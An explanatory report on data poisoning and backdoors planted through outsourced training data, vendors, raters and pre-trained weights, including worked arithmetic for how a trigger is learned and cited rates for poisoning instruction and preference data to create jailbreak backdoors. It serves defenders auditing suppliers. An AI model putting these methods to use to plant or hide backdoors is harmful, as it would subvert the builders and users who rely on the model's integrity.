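# Data poisoning through outsourced training data and fine-tuned pre-trained models

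## What data poisoning is and why uninspected data allows it

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone changes, adds or relabels a machine-learning model's training examples so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. It concerns anyone who builds a model from other people's material, such as labelled examples bought from contractors, public datasets, training data written by another model, or a model that another organisation has already trained. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its catalogue of attacks on AI systems that different organisations often handle data collection, training, deployment and application development for generative AI. Each of them has some influence on what the finished model does, and a builder who does not inspect what they supply leaves them free to use that influence.

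### Training, weights and fine-tuning

A model is a long calculation that turns an input into an output, such as a photograph into the words "stop sign" or a question into an answer. The calculation contains adjustable numbers called weights, often billions of them, and training means setting them. To train a model, the builder needs examples, each pairing an input with the output a good model should give (the label), and a loss, a number that grows as the model's outputs move away from the labels.

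Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, describe the standard procedure. The computer starts from random weights, takes a small random batch of examples, works out which way to nudge every weight so that the loss on that batch falls, nudges them all, and goes on to the next batch:

new weights = old weights − η × (gradient of the loss on the batch)

The gradient points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the update has a minus sign, and η sets the step size. After enough rounds, the model reproduces most of the labels and, if the examples were representative, does well on inputs it was not trained on. No step in this procedure checks whether an example was supplied in good faith.

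Training a model from random weights takes a lot of data and computing, so most builders begin with a pre-trained model (or base model), which someone else has already trained, usually on a large, general collection of text or images. They then fine-tune it, which means they continue training it on a smaller dataset for a particular use. A clinic might fine-tune a general language model on a few thousand medical questions and answers. Jagielski and colleagues note that builders commonly adapt a pre-trained model either by updating all its weights or by freezing every layer except the last. The second method keeps nearly the whole model exactly as the weights publisher, the party that released it, left it.

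### The poisoned objective

Call the honest training set D. The builder wants the weights that make the loss on D as small as possible. An attacker who can get examples into the set adds a second group, Dp, and the training procedure then minimises

ℓ(D ∪ Dp, f) instead of ℓ(D, f)

where f is the model, ℓ is the loss, and ∪ means that the two sets have gone into one pile. The notation comes from Jagielski and colleagues. One pile is all the builder has. No column in the file marks the rows that belong to Dp, and the loss treats every row alike.

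Since the loss is an average over examples, it splits into two parts. If a share p of the examples comes from the attacker, training pushes down

(1 − p) × (average loss on D) + p × (average loss on Dp)

The share p is the poisoning rate. Even at a rate of 1%, the second part of the loss can affect what the model learns. Its effect would be negligible if fitting Dp always worsened the fit to D, because the weights would then settle close to the values that best fit D. But if every poisoned example contains an odd pattern that occurs nowhere in D, the model can fit both. It can fit D in the ordinary way and fit Dp with a separate rule (when the pattern is there, give this output), barely increasing the first part of the loss. Training tends to find such a solution because its total loss is lower. Behaviour that appears only when a particular pattern is in the input is a backdoor, and the pattern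 is its trigger.

The knowledge an attacker needs for this varies. Jagielski and colleagues assumed an attacker who can only add examples and cannot see the weights or the training set, but who has a similar dataset and enough computing power to train a comparable model. An outside data supplier is in roughly this position. A publisher of model weights is in a better one. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes data poisoning, where the victim runs the training, from model poisoning, where the attacker runs it and can change the loss function as well as the data before handing over the model.

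### What the attacker is after

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, sorts attacks by aim. It uses the example of a model that distinguishes stop signs from speed-limit signs.

An attacker may want the model to perform badly. Enough misleading examples near the boundary between the two kinds of sign will shift that boundary, and the model will then misread signs across the whole range. But NIST says that an attacker who only flips labels may need to poison a large percentage of the data, and that the damage usually shows in standard performance figures.

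An attacker may instead want errors only on chosen inputs and good behaviour everywhere else. For example, the model might read every sign correctly except the stop sign at one junction, because the attacker used a photograph of that sign to prepare the poison. The attacker must know the target in advance, and Cinà and colleagues do not expect such attacks to carry over to other inputs of the same class. Jagielski and colleagues loosened this restriction by targeting a whole group of similar inputs. With 126 added examples, they produced a 74% error rate on one such group in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, while accuracy on the remaining images stayed close to that of a clean model.

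In a backdoor attack, the attacker chooses a pattern that will act as a trigger, instead of a specific target. Fendley and colleagues recount that in the first demonstration on deep neural networks, researchers put digital stickers on stop signs in the training images and changed the labels, so the model learned to misread signs with the sticker. In text, the trigger can be a word, a sentence or a writing style, according to *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026). Fendley and colleagues also describe attacks triggered by any input on a given topic, such as political issues, without altering the input. If the trigger is a sticker or a rare string of characters, the attacker needs access to both the training data and the inputs of the deployed model, and a data supplier may well lack the second. The attacker doesn't need access to those inputs when the trigger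 is a topic, because ordinary users will raise it themselves.

Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. They insert the trigger into each input in a test set, score each of the model's outputs 1 for a success or 0 for a failure, and average the scores. If 970 of 1,000 triggered inputs produce the attacker's output, the rate is 97%. When the output is free text, the score can be any number from 0 to 1, such as a rating of how insulting an answer is. A builder with a suspicious dataset can't compute this rate because, unlike researchers who planted the trigger themselves, the builder doesn't know what it is.

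Some attacks, called clean-label poisoning, work without relabelling, so every example still carries a label that a reviewer would call correct. NIST gives malware detection as a realistic case. Anyone can submit a program file to a threat-intelligence platform, but antivirus software assigns the label, so the attacker controls only the file. Clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned examples. Fendley and colleagues point out that they are also harder to carry out on text than on images, because inserting a single "no" can reverse a sentence's meaning. Attackers therefore use synonyms or paraphrase.

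Data poisoning predates today's language models. In 2004 several researchers tested whether spammers could mislead statistical spam filters by padding spam with innocent words. Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to the messages they used to train and test a filter, and its precision (the share of messages it marked as spam that really were spam) fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. NIST dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms, so the starting date depends on what counts as poisoning. By 2012 researchers could calculate damaging training examples for support vector machines, which are classifiers that draw a boundary between two classes. Cinà and colleagues date the first targeted attacks and backdoors, both against neural networks, to 2017.

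Data poisoning changes a model's weights during training, whereas prompt injection acts on a model already in use. NIST attributes prompt injection to language models receiving instructions and data through the same channel, so a model can treat text in a document or web page as an instruction. This leaves the weights unchanged, and the effect ends once the document is removed from the model's input. Deleting a poisoned file after training does not undo its effect on the weights. A filter on the deployed model's inputs might catch a trigger, but it does not remove the backdoor.

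### Why a good test score says nothing about a backdoor

Builders usually test a model by running it on a few thousand examples held back from training and reporting its accuracy, the share it gets right. This catches an attack meant to make the model perform badly, but it does not catch a backdoor. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) defines a backdoor attack as one that makes the model respond to the trigger while leaving its performance on ordinary inputs about the same as it would have been otherwise. The builder's test measures performance on ordinary inputs, so a successful backdoor has little effect on the reported accuracy.

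Testing a model on normal inputs is unlikely to reveal a trigger. Suppose the trigger appears by chance in 1 of every 100,000 normal inputs. A test set of 10,000 normal inputs then contains 0.1 triggered inputs on average, and about nine in ten such test sets contain none. If one is included and the model gets it wrong, a score of 95.00% falls to 94.99%, a change too small for anyone to investigate. If the attacker invents a trigger that never appears in normal inputs, no test set of normal inputs will contain it, however large the set is.

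A test result is evidence about a backdoor only to the extent that clean and backdoored models would score differently, and here they score the same. A builder who thought there was a 1-in-50 chance of a backdoor before seeing 95% accuracy should still think the chance is 1 in 50 afterwards.

Heavy poisoning could, however, be noticeable. Fendley and colleagues note that as the poisoning rate goes up, the attack success rate rises and performance on clean inputs gets worse. To notice that drop, the builder would need to know what an unpoisoned model scores on the same task, and someone who has only the poisoned dataset has no such model to compare with.

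The origin of the test set also matters. Many builders buy one dataset, shuffle it, train on most of it and test on the rest. If 1% of the dataset carries a trigger and a false label, then on average so does 1% of the test set, or 100 examples in 10,000. A backdoored model gives the attacker's label on those 100 and is marked correct, so it can score up to one percentage point higher than a clean model that gives the true labels. A test set from an independent source removes this distortion, but it contains no triggers and so can't reveal the backdoor.

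The same problem is worse with model weights trained by someone else. Cinà and colleagues observe that a contractor hired to train a model must keep its accuracy high to pass the client's validation. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) argues that a malicious trainer can, in theory, produce a model that looks exactly like an honestly trained one but makes errors on slightly altered inputs that only the holder of a secret key can construct. This result applies to someone who controls the training process, and a data supplier has less control.

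Poisoning happens outside laboratories. Cinà and colleagues list Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which picked up offensive statements from its users, and a group of extremists who submitted wrongly labelled pictures to distort Google's image search. People noticed both cases because the damage was visible in ordinary use. A backdoor that worked as intended would not be visible in ordinary use, so we cannot tell from lists of known incidents how common backdoors are.

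### Why builders do not read the data

Checking training data for poison by reading all of it is slow for an instruction dataset and impractical for pre-training data. An instruction dataset consists of requests paired with good answers. At one minute per example, one person would need about 867 hours to read 52,000 examples, or nearly 22 forty-hour weeks, with no second opinion on any of them. A billion web pages of pre-training data would take 16.7 million hours at the same pace, or more than 8,000 working years. According to *New Emerged Security and Privacy of Pre-trained Model* (2024), pre-trained models are open to poisoning because their datasets are too large for people to clean thoroughly. Reading a random sample takes less time, but the sample will usually miss rare poison.

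Cost also explains why the data came from outside. Gathering and labelling examples is slow and expensive, and Cinà and colleagues describe organisations that cannot afford it and so turn to sources they have no reason to trust. Reviewing all the data would cancel much of the saving. Some collection methods let strangers add data almost for free. Jagielski and colleagues mention GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, whose training set included web pages that had drawn interest from at least three users of the discussion site Reddit. Someone with a handful of accounts could have added their own text.

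Reading every training example would not be enough to catch poisoning, because the reader would also have to recognise a poisoned example on sight. Khaddaj and colleagues pasted hats onto cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, without changing the labels. A reviewer who checked every image would find correctly labelled cats, some of them in hats. But models trained on the set were more likely to predict "cat" when the researchers added a hat to a picture of something else. The poison is a correlation across many images, so a person who judges them one at a time doesn't see it.

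ImageNet also contains such patterns by accident. A tennis ball in a picture pushes a classifier towards the answer "tennis ball", whatever else the picture shows. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude from cases like these that no method can, in general, tell a planted trigger from a natural feature without some assumption about the data or the attack. Reviewers can still catch careless poisoning, such as plainly wrong labels or strings of nonsense. Detection software can catch more if its assumption is right. Khaddaj and colleagues assumed that the trigger would affect the model more strongly than any natural feature in the dataset, and the detector they built on that assumption worked against a range of standard attacks. An attacker who knows which assumption a builder relies on can try to design poison that violates it.

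## Tracing who supplied the data and the weights

A builder who can't read every training example can still find out who could have written one. The first procedure is an inventory of every party that can alter the training set or the starting weights. It includes anyone who writes, labels, rates, selects or stores the training examples, as well as anyone who trained the starting weights or runs the site the builder downloads them from.

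For each party, the builder notes what that party controls, what it knows about the rest of the project, and who checks its work. The party's knowledge matters because some attacks need information that an outsider may lack, such as which pre-trained model the builder will use. The note on checking is often the most revealing, since it may show that nobody checks the party's work or that the party checks its own.

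### Three arrangements

How long the list gets depends on how much of the work the builder keeps. Cinà and colleagues separate three arrangements.

In the first case, the builder collects outside data and trains a model on it, starting from random weights, so outsiders control only the examples. One example can still have two suppliers. In a shorter companion article, *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning*, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) mention builders of security software who download malware labels from an outside service. The inventory lists the person who wrote the program file and the service that labelled it as separate entries.

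In the second arrangement, the builder fine-tunes a pre-trained model. The weights publisher has set the starting weights, and a data supplier (any outside party whose examples, labels or ratings enter the training set) has provided the new examples. Either could be dishonest without the other. The data supplier may also know more than it would in the first arrangement, because anyone can study a publicly released base model. The companion article describes an attack that depends on this knowledge. The attacker slightly alters training images so that the base model's frozen layers represent them almost exactly as they represent one chosen target image. The fine-tuned model then confuses the altered images with the target, but the attack fails if the builder also updates those layers. It is therefore worth recording whether the data supplier knows the name of the base model and whether fine-tuning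 will change all of its weights.

In the third, the builder outsources the whole training run, sending a contractor the dataset and a description of the model and getting back either the finished weights or online access to them. Even if every example the builder sent was sound, the contractor can poison the model during training, and a backdoored model can pass the builder's tests on data the contractor has never seen. The companion article treats federated learning, in which many participants jointly train a shared model, as a special case of this arrangement, with every participant in the contractor's position.

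### An inventory for a customer-service agent

Suppose a firm wants an agent that answers customers' questions and issues refunds. It downloads a pre-trained language model and fine-tunes it on 25,000 examples. A vendor with 50 writers supplies 20,000 dialogues. The firm produces another 4,000 examples by giving practice tasks to a larger model and recording what it observes and does. These records are called traces. The larger model is called the teacher, and the model trained on its output is the student. The last 1,000 examples are transcripts from the firm's own support desk. The figures are invented, but this mixture of sources is ordinary.

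| Party | What it can write to | What it knows | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights publisher | All the starting weights | Nothing about this firm | The firm, with accuracy tests |
| Publisher of an earlier model, if the base model grew out of one | The weights from which the later publisher started | Nothing about this firm | The later publisher, perhaps |
| Download site | The weights file | Which account downloaded it | The firm, if it compares hashes |
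| Dialogue vendor | 20,000 dialogues (80% of examples) | The firm's instructions, possibly the base model | The firm, which reads 500 dialogues |
| One of the vendor's writers | About 400 dialogues (1.6%) | The writing instructions | The vendor |
| Provider of the teacher | 4,000 traces (16%) | Every practice task the firm sends | A program that tests whether the task was completed |
| Authors of web pages the teacher reads | Part of any trace in which their page appears | Usually nothing about the firm | Nobody |
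| Customers in the transcripts | Their side of 1,000 conversations (4%) | How the support desk replies | Support staff, for other reasons |

The table has eight rows because it traces who is behind each supplier, whereas a purchasing department would probably have listed only three suppliers (the model, the vendor and the teacher). The vendor's single invoice covers 50 people, each of whom can set the content of 1.6% of the training set. People who write web pages have no contract with the firm, but they could still attempt environment poisoning, which means planting content where a data-collecting agent will encounter it, so that the agent records poisoned traces.

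The list could go on indefinitely, because the teacher and base models have their own data suppliers. The firm can reasonably stop when nobody upstream will answer questions. It should then write "unknown" in the table instead of deleting the row, because an unknown party can alter the model just as well as a named one.

The firm can easily close some gaps once it has written them down. It can limit which sites the teacher visits and ask the vendor to label every dialogue with its writer's number. If it later finds five poisoned dialogues, all with the same number, it can pull that writer's other 395 and examine them before retraining. Cinà and colleagues recommend audit trails for this reason, along with access controls that let only trusted people change or approve training data. They also suggest randomly varying when and where data is collected, which makes it harder for any one supplier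 to be sure its data will be used.

### Reuse of other people's models

According to NIST, developers of generative AI commonly use foundation models (large, general pre-trained models) from third parties. Well-funded companies do this too. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, released a coding model called Composer 2 in March 2026. According to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company started with Kimi K2.5, a model with 1.04 trillion weights, and trained it further, first on a large dataset of mostly code and then by rewarding it for good work on programming tasks.

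Cursor chose the base model by how well it ran and by internal evaluations. The evaluations measured how well a candidate predicted Cursor's own code, how much it knew about coding and how well it kept track of a changing state. These are reasonable ways to pick a capable model, but a backdoored model could do well on all of them.

eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that users spotted references to Kimi, a Moonshot AI model, and pressed Cursor for an explanation, and that the company then confirmed it had built Composer 2 on Kimi. A Cursor vice-president said that only about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 went into the base model. Customers can't tell from that share how much of the base model's behaviour survived, because a backdoor could outlast a great deal of later training if none of that training involved its trigger.

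Before the confirmation, a firm using Composer 2 as a teacher might not have known that Moonshot AI was upstream, and its inventory would then have been missing a row. Nothing in this history suggests that anyone poisoned Kimi K2.5. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from deeplearning.ai, reports that Cursor is now training new models from scratch. The inventory for those models would drop Moonshot AI as a weights publisher and add everyone who supplied the pre-training data.

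### What organisations fear and what they check

For *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations and asked which attack would affect each organisation most. Poisoning received ten answers, more than any other attack, and backdoored models received four. Nobody named an attack on the machine-learning supply chain. Respondents could choose only one threat, so this doesn't mean they thought suppliers were harmless. It is still odd given the other answers, because a supplier is an obvious route for poisoning.

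Of the 25 of these organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. Only five of the 28 claimed a working knowledge of attacks on such systems, and six were ready to assign staff to the problem. Many security analysts assumed that the popular toolkits for building models were already secure against manipulation, and one respondent who rented machine learning as a service expected the provider to handle robustness. The sample contained no startups and leaned towards fields such as banking, healthcare and cybersecurity, so if anything it probably made industry look better prepared than it was.

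That was six years ago, before most firms had a language model to fine-tune. More recent surveys mostly count attacks. In a 2025 survey of 3,001 security managers in the UK and US by IO, a company that sells security and privacy compliance services, 26% (about 780) said their organisations had fallen victim to AI data poisoning in the past year. IBM's *2025 Cost of a Data Breach Report* found that 13% of organisations had experienced an attack affecting their AI models or applications. IBM's category is much wider because it includes attacks unrelated to training data, yet its figure is half as large.

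The two surveys asked different people different questions, so their results need not agree, but the IO figure is hard to accept as a measure of poisoning. Respondents classified their own incidents, and the victim of a successful backdoor would have little to report. Some respondents may have counted corrupted or low-quality data, or attacks on a chatbot already in use. In a Gartner (2025) survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 32% reported attacks through an AI application's prompt, which do not change the weights. IO also sells help with the problem it was measuring. None of these percentages measures how many firms inspect the data and weights they acquire.

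There is a little evidence on why inspection might be rare. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) cites an earlier study of 72 participants, in which machine-learning practitioners had low awareness of security threats because functionality came first in their work.

### Cases outside the laboratory

Only some reports of poisoned AI involve a model learning what an attacker wanted. The clearest public cases come from systems that learned from data anyone could contribute. Besides Tay and the mislabelled pictures in Google's image search, Cinà and colleagues mention a Chinese and a Korean chatbot that ended up like Tay, and an attack on search engines' auto-complete. The attackers in the image-search case didn't need access to Google's systems, because Google collected what they had put on the web.

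No paid data vendor or weights publisher appears as the culprit in any of these cases. That is mild reassurance at best for a buyer, because the list dates from 2022 and covers only attacks that people noticed. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) cites 15 interviews with practitioners that turned up rudimentary attacks on AI in use, so some incidents evidently stay out of the news.

Researchers have demonstrated ways to poison training data, but their demonstrations don't show that criminals have used them. Some large image datasets are lists of web addresses, and each buyer downloads the pictures from those addresses. If a site's owner lets its domain name expire, whoever buys the name controls what later buyers of the dataset download from that site. *AI Data Security* (2025), a guidance sheet that the US National Security Agency wrote with the US agency CISA, the FBI and the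 Australian, New Zealand and British cyber-security centres, says that enough control for effective poisoning costs roughly $1,000 in many instances, and cost $60 for one dataset of about 700 million images. It also cites an estimate that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia by editing it shortly before the site takes the scheduled snapshots that AI developers download.

Demonstrations that train a model on poisoned data may overstate how well an attack would work in practice. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) repeated several published attacks on image classifiers under common conditions in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*. One attack succeeded in 92% of trials in its original set-up and another in 88%. When training included random flips and crops of the images, which is standard practice, the rates fell to 51% and 19%. The attackers had tuned their poison to a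 particular way of training, but a real supplier might not know how the buyer trains.

An intruder who breaches a data vendor can steal a customer's dataset by copying it, without changing the examples. To poison them, the intruder needs permission to change files or a way to change them without it. A buyer who hears of a breach should therefore ask whether the intruder could write to the dataset, and compare the current files with a copy made before the break-in.

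Malware in a model file is a separate threat from data poisoning. Some model file formats can contain code that runs when a user opens the file, and an attacker can use it to steal passwords or take over the computer, even if the model has learned nothing unusual. Virus scanners and safer file formats deal with much of this danger, but they address only code, and a backdoor consists of ordinary numbers among billions of others. NIST says that scanning model files helps with some supply-chain risks but that finding poisoned models requires new approaches.

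### What hashes, signatures and bills of materials prove

The inventory lists the parties. A provenance record also documents who made a dataset or model, what they made it from, and whether it has changed since. Builders create these records with a few standard tools.

A cryptographic hash is a short string that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single character in the file gives a completely different string, and there is no practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. If the weights publisher posts the hash of its model, the firm can calculate the hash of its downloaded copy and compare the two. A match means the files are identical. This check offers less protection if the hash is on the same download site as the file, since an intruder who replaces one can replace the other.

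A digital signature addresses that weakness. The publisher signs the hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If the check succeeds, the file is the one signed with the publisher's key. An intruder at the download site could not sign a replacement file without also stealing that key.

A bill of materials lists the components of a model, such as the base model, the datasets and the software used in training, preferably with a version and a hash for each. Composer 2's customers would have learned about Kimi K2.5 straight away from such a list. Customers have to rely on the supplier to make the list complete and truthful, because no calculation on a finished model can identify every dataset used to train it.

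If one of the vendor's writers slips poisoned dialogues into the batch, the vendor still exports the file, calculates its hash, signs it and sends an accurate bill of materials. The firm's checks all succeed because they confirm only that the file came from the vendor and is unchanged, not that its contents are safe. The tools protect against someone who alters the file after the vendor signs it. If the vendor or its staff poisoned the data, the tools help only later. The vendor can't quietly replace the file and deny what it sold, and the firm can work out which of its other models used the same batch.

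Hashes would help more directly with the image datasets that have expired web addresses. The curator records a hash for each picture when compiling the list, and the buyer discards any download that doesn't match. This also discards pictures that a site owner has merely resized, since any change to the file causes a mismatch, whether or not it is malicious. The check also requires a trustworthy original to compare with. NSA and its partners point out that data from a general web crawl has none, because no curator ever looked at a first version.

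### What official guidance asks of buyers

The 2025 sheet asks buyers to do most of this and to keep doing it after the data arrives. It says a buyer should check a dataset for malicious or inaccurate material before accepting it, then sign it on arrival. Anyone who later revises the data should sign the revision, and the whole history should go into a ledger from which no one can delete entries unnoticed. If the database fails its certificate check at the start of a training run, the sheet advises aborting the run and auditing the database. It advises organisations without the resources for this work to avoid web-crawled datasets until some system for establishing trust exists.

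NSA and its partners say that the developer of a foundation model needs to be able to give assurances about the data and sources it used, and to certify that the training data contained no known compromised data. They advise caution with any model that lacks such assurances. However, a developer who has never searched for poisoned data can truthfully certify that it knows of none. The agencies also suggest that suppliers describe their filtering methods and provide test results to show how well those methods work, which is more useful to a buyer. They concede that filtering web-scale data remains "a best-effort endeavor".

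The sheet's advice on telling poisoning from ordinary drift (the gradual change in a system's inputs over time) could mislead a buyer who worries about backdoors. According to the sheet, a slow decline in performance suggests drift and an abrupt change suggests an attack. That test may work for sabotage begun after the system is running, but a model with a backdoor from its first day shows no change on ordinary inputs.

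The current NIST catalogue, from March 2025, contains similar guidance on provenance and describes hash checks on web downloads as a basic integrity measure. Its most useful addition for a buyer whose inventory still has unknowns is the recommendation to treat the model as an untrusted component and design the application so that attacker-controlled outputs can do less damage. The firm with the refund agent could let it approve refunds up to £50 and send anything larger to a member of staff. That limit would apply whether the poison came from the vendor, the teacher or the base model, although someone who knew the trigger could still collect £50 at a time until the firm noticed.

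## Accepting data written or labelled by outside people

The firm with the refund agent buys 20,000 dialogues from a vendor and reads 500 of them. Whether the other 19,500 could plant a backdoor depends largely on what their makers could change. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) sorts attackers by their access. Some can change the training data, some can edit the weights, some publish adapters (small add-on files of weights) for others to download, and some can only upload examples to a company's fine-tuning service. Most research assumes the attacker can change only the training data, as is true of anyone who sells or contributes examples.

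### What each outsider can change

To plant a backdoor with mislabelled examples, an attacker must add a pattern to some inputs and give those same inputs the wrong label. Many jobs in data production let a worker do only one of these.

| Position | Can it put a pattern into the input? | Can it set the outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| Labeller, who labels items the buyer supplies | No | Yes |
| Writer, who composes the request and the answer | Yes | Yes |
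| Rater, who picks the better of two answers | Only if the job includes writing the request | It sets the preference but not the wording of the answers |
| Vendor | Yes | Yes, and it also controls any test split it delivers |

A labeller who can't add a pattern to the data can still use one that is already there, for example by marking every review that mentions a certain brand as favourable. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) similarly distinguishes writers from raters. It notes that people who write answers can supply bad ones, but the attacker it studies can only reverse preferences.

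Writers' work is also the hardest to check. A reviewer can see that a stop sign has been mislabelled "speed limit", but *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) points out that open-ended questions have no ground-truth label. If an answer recommends one airline slightly too warmly, the reviewer has no correct answer to compare it with.

The vendor can do everything its staff can do, and it can also alter their work before delivering it to the buyer. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI answers. The study's website then, 200 times in total, showed them the answer they had rejected, told them they had selected it, and asked them to justify the choice. They failed to notice 91% of the swaps. A vendor whose software recorded the opposite of what its raters chose would probably get few complaints, so asking raters to confirm their own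 choices is a weak check on the vendor.

The outside people who write or label the data don't control the training run. The buyer picks the base model, decides how many times training passes over the data, and may discard examples. An attack tuned to one way of training can do much worse under another, as Schwarzschild and colleagues found with images.

A writer who plants a trigger also needs a way to enter it once the model is in use, unless the trigger is a topic. Someone who poisons a model that sorts a hospital's internal notes would need an accomplice in the hospital. The refund agent is a much easier target because anyone can become a customer and type the trigger. It is therefore worth adding a column to the inventory that records whether each supplier's people could reach the finished model's inputs.

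### How a model learns a trigger from mislabelled examples

Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, explain the mechanism with a very simple model that decides whether a review is positive. It has one weight for each word. It adds up the weights of the words in the review to get a score s, and turns the score into a probability:

p(positive) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

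Suppose the trigger is a name that hardly ever occurs in the honest data, so its weight starts at 0. The attacker takes a harsh review with a score of −4, which the model thinks has a 1.8% chance of being positive, inserts the name once and labels the review positive. The model is now badly wrong about this example, and training corrects it by raising the weight of every word in the review. The size of the push on the name's weight is

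1 / (1 + e^s)

which comes to 0.98 here, close to the maximum of 1.

The same correction also raises the weights of harsh words such as "dreadful". But the honest data contains many reviews labelled negative that use "dreadful", and those push its weight back down. Hardly any honest reviews push the name's weight down, so it keeps rising over many poisoned reviews, in smaller and smaller steps as the model starts to predict their labels.

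Suppose the name ends up adding 6 to a review's score. A new harsh review that would otherwise score −4 scores +2 if it contains the name, and the model gives it an 88% chance of being positive. Without the name it still scores −4, so the model handles ordinary reviews as before.

Wan and colleagues chose poison for language models by approximating them as much smaller models with one weight per word. The poison affected a wider range of tasks than randomly chosen examples did.

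### Why clean-label poisoning is harder

If a clean-label attacker inserts the name into a glowing review with a score of +4 and leaves the correct label on it, the same arithmetic gives a push of only 0.018 on the name's weight, about one fifty-fifth of what the mislabelled review produced. The push is small because the model already predicts the correct label from the other words.

A clean-label attacker therefore needs correctly labelled examples that the model would probably get wrong, such as lukewarm reviews that are only just positive. There are fewer of these, and the model learns the trigger less well from each one than it would from a mislabelled example. But they pass a label check, and Wan and colleagues note that they still work if the buyer discards the supplier's labels and assigns its own, because an honest labeller would give the same ones.

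In *Wicked Oddities*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested how well a clean-label attack works when the attacker knows very little. The attacker supplies images for only one class, as a local collector might when a buyer gathers photographs of plants from many countries. The attacker doesn't know what model the buyer will train, how training will run or what the other classes look like. They add a trigger to some of their own images and leave the labels correct, aiming to make the trained model assign any image with the trigger to the class they supplied.

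The attacker's one advantage is choosing which images to alter. Nguyen and colleagues reasoned that a model will rely on the trigger when an image looks unlike the rest of its class. They used a public pre-trained model to find such images, then tried three existing triggers on CIFAR-10, altering 5% of one class, or 0.5% of the whole training set. On one common network, with an image patch as the trigger, the attack succeeded on 31% of triggered test images when they chose the training images at random and on 90% when they chose unusual ones. Success rates for the other two triggers rose from 29% to 48% and from 50% to 82%. In a separate test with a stronger trigger and only 25 altered images, the success rate was 13% with typical images and 90% with unusual ones.

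The attack did much worse on a set of traffic signs. Even with 20% of the class altered, the image patch never got above 22%, and the other two triggers reached at most 52% and 59%. The class was a smaller part of that dataset, so 20% of it was only 0.76% of the whole. An attacker who has never seen the other classes can't easily predict which of these results to expect.

### Instruction data

For language models, the early evidence on bought or crowdsourced examples comes from Wan and colleagues. They fine-tuned models with 770 million to 11 billion weights on instruction data, and their attacker could add a few dozen to a few hundred examples but couldn't see the weights. In the main experiment, they trained the models on about 500 examples from each of ten datasets on sentiment and toxic language, five of which they had poisoned. They then inserted the trigger, an ordinary name, into negative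 texts from 13 tasks that the models had never trained on, and counted how many the models called positive.

With 100 mislabelled examples, about 2% of the training set, the models got 92.8% of these texts wrong. With clean-label examples, they got 55.6% wrong after 100 examples, 71.6% after 200 and 77.6% after 400. Accuracy on ordinary inputs did not change. The poison also spread from film reviews and similar material to tasks in which the attacker had placed no examples, because instruction-trained models apply what they learn to new tasks, which is also what makes them useful.

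The 3-billion-weight model made more than twice as many of these errors as the smallest one, and Wan and colleagues worried that the problem would grow with model size. But in their second experiment, where the trigger was meant to spoil the output on any task, the largest model lost 25 points and the smallest lost 37.

These models are small and old, but suppliers still have the same opportunity to poison the data. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) describes instruction tuning as vulnerable to poisoning, especially when the data comes from human annotators or open sources.

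### Is preference data a harder target?

Many builders follow instruction training with a stage based on preferences. A rater sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the builder trains a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. The language model then responds to a set of requests, and training adjusts it towards answers that the reward model scores highly.

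*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) considers an attacker who both writes requests and ranks the answers to them. The attacker wants a model that will comply with any harmful request containing the trigger. Rando and Tramèr simulated this by altering a public Anthropic dataset of about 42,500 preferences, in which the same person had written each request and ranked its answers.

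Corrupting the reward model took 212 poisoned examples, or 0.5% of the data. When the trigger was present, the share of test pairs in which it scored the safer answer higher fell from 73% to 43%. It was as accurate as before on ordinary pairs. But the language model itself stayed safe at that level, and the backdoor appeared only when about 5% of the data, more than 2,100 examples, was poisoned. Rando and Tramèr attribute this gap to the attacker's limited control, since a rater can't write the answers and the reward model, not the rater, scores them in the final stage. Poisoning 3% of the data was enough if that stage lasted twice as long or if the attacker targeted a single harmful topic.

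They thought poisoning 5% of the data might be impractical. In a project with 50 raters who do equal amounts of work, 5% is the output of two and a half people, so poisoning that much would take a conspiracy among raters or a dishonest vendor.

Later work lowered the figure, but only for an attacker who knows a great deal. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a newer method that trains the language model directly on the preferences, without a reward model. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, poisoned DPO training with the same Anthropic data. They still needed to poison 4–5% of the examples when they picked them at random, but 0.5% had a similar effect when they picked the most influential ones. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, the model's answers to triggered requests averaged 3.42 with 0.5% picked for influence and 3.43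 with 4% picked at random.

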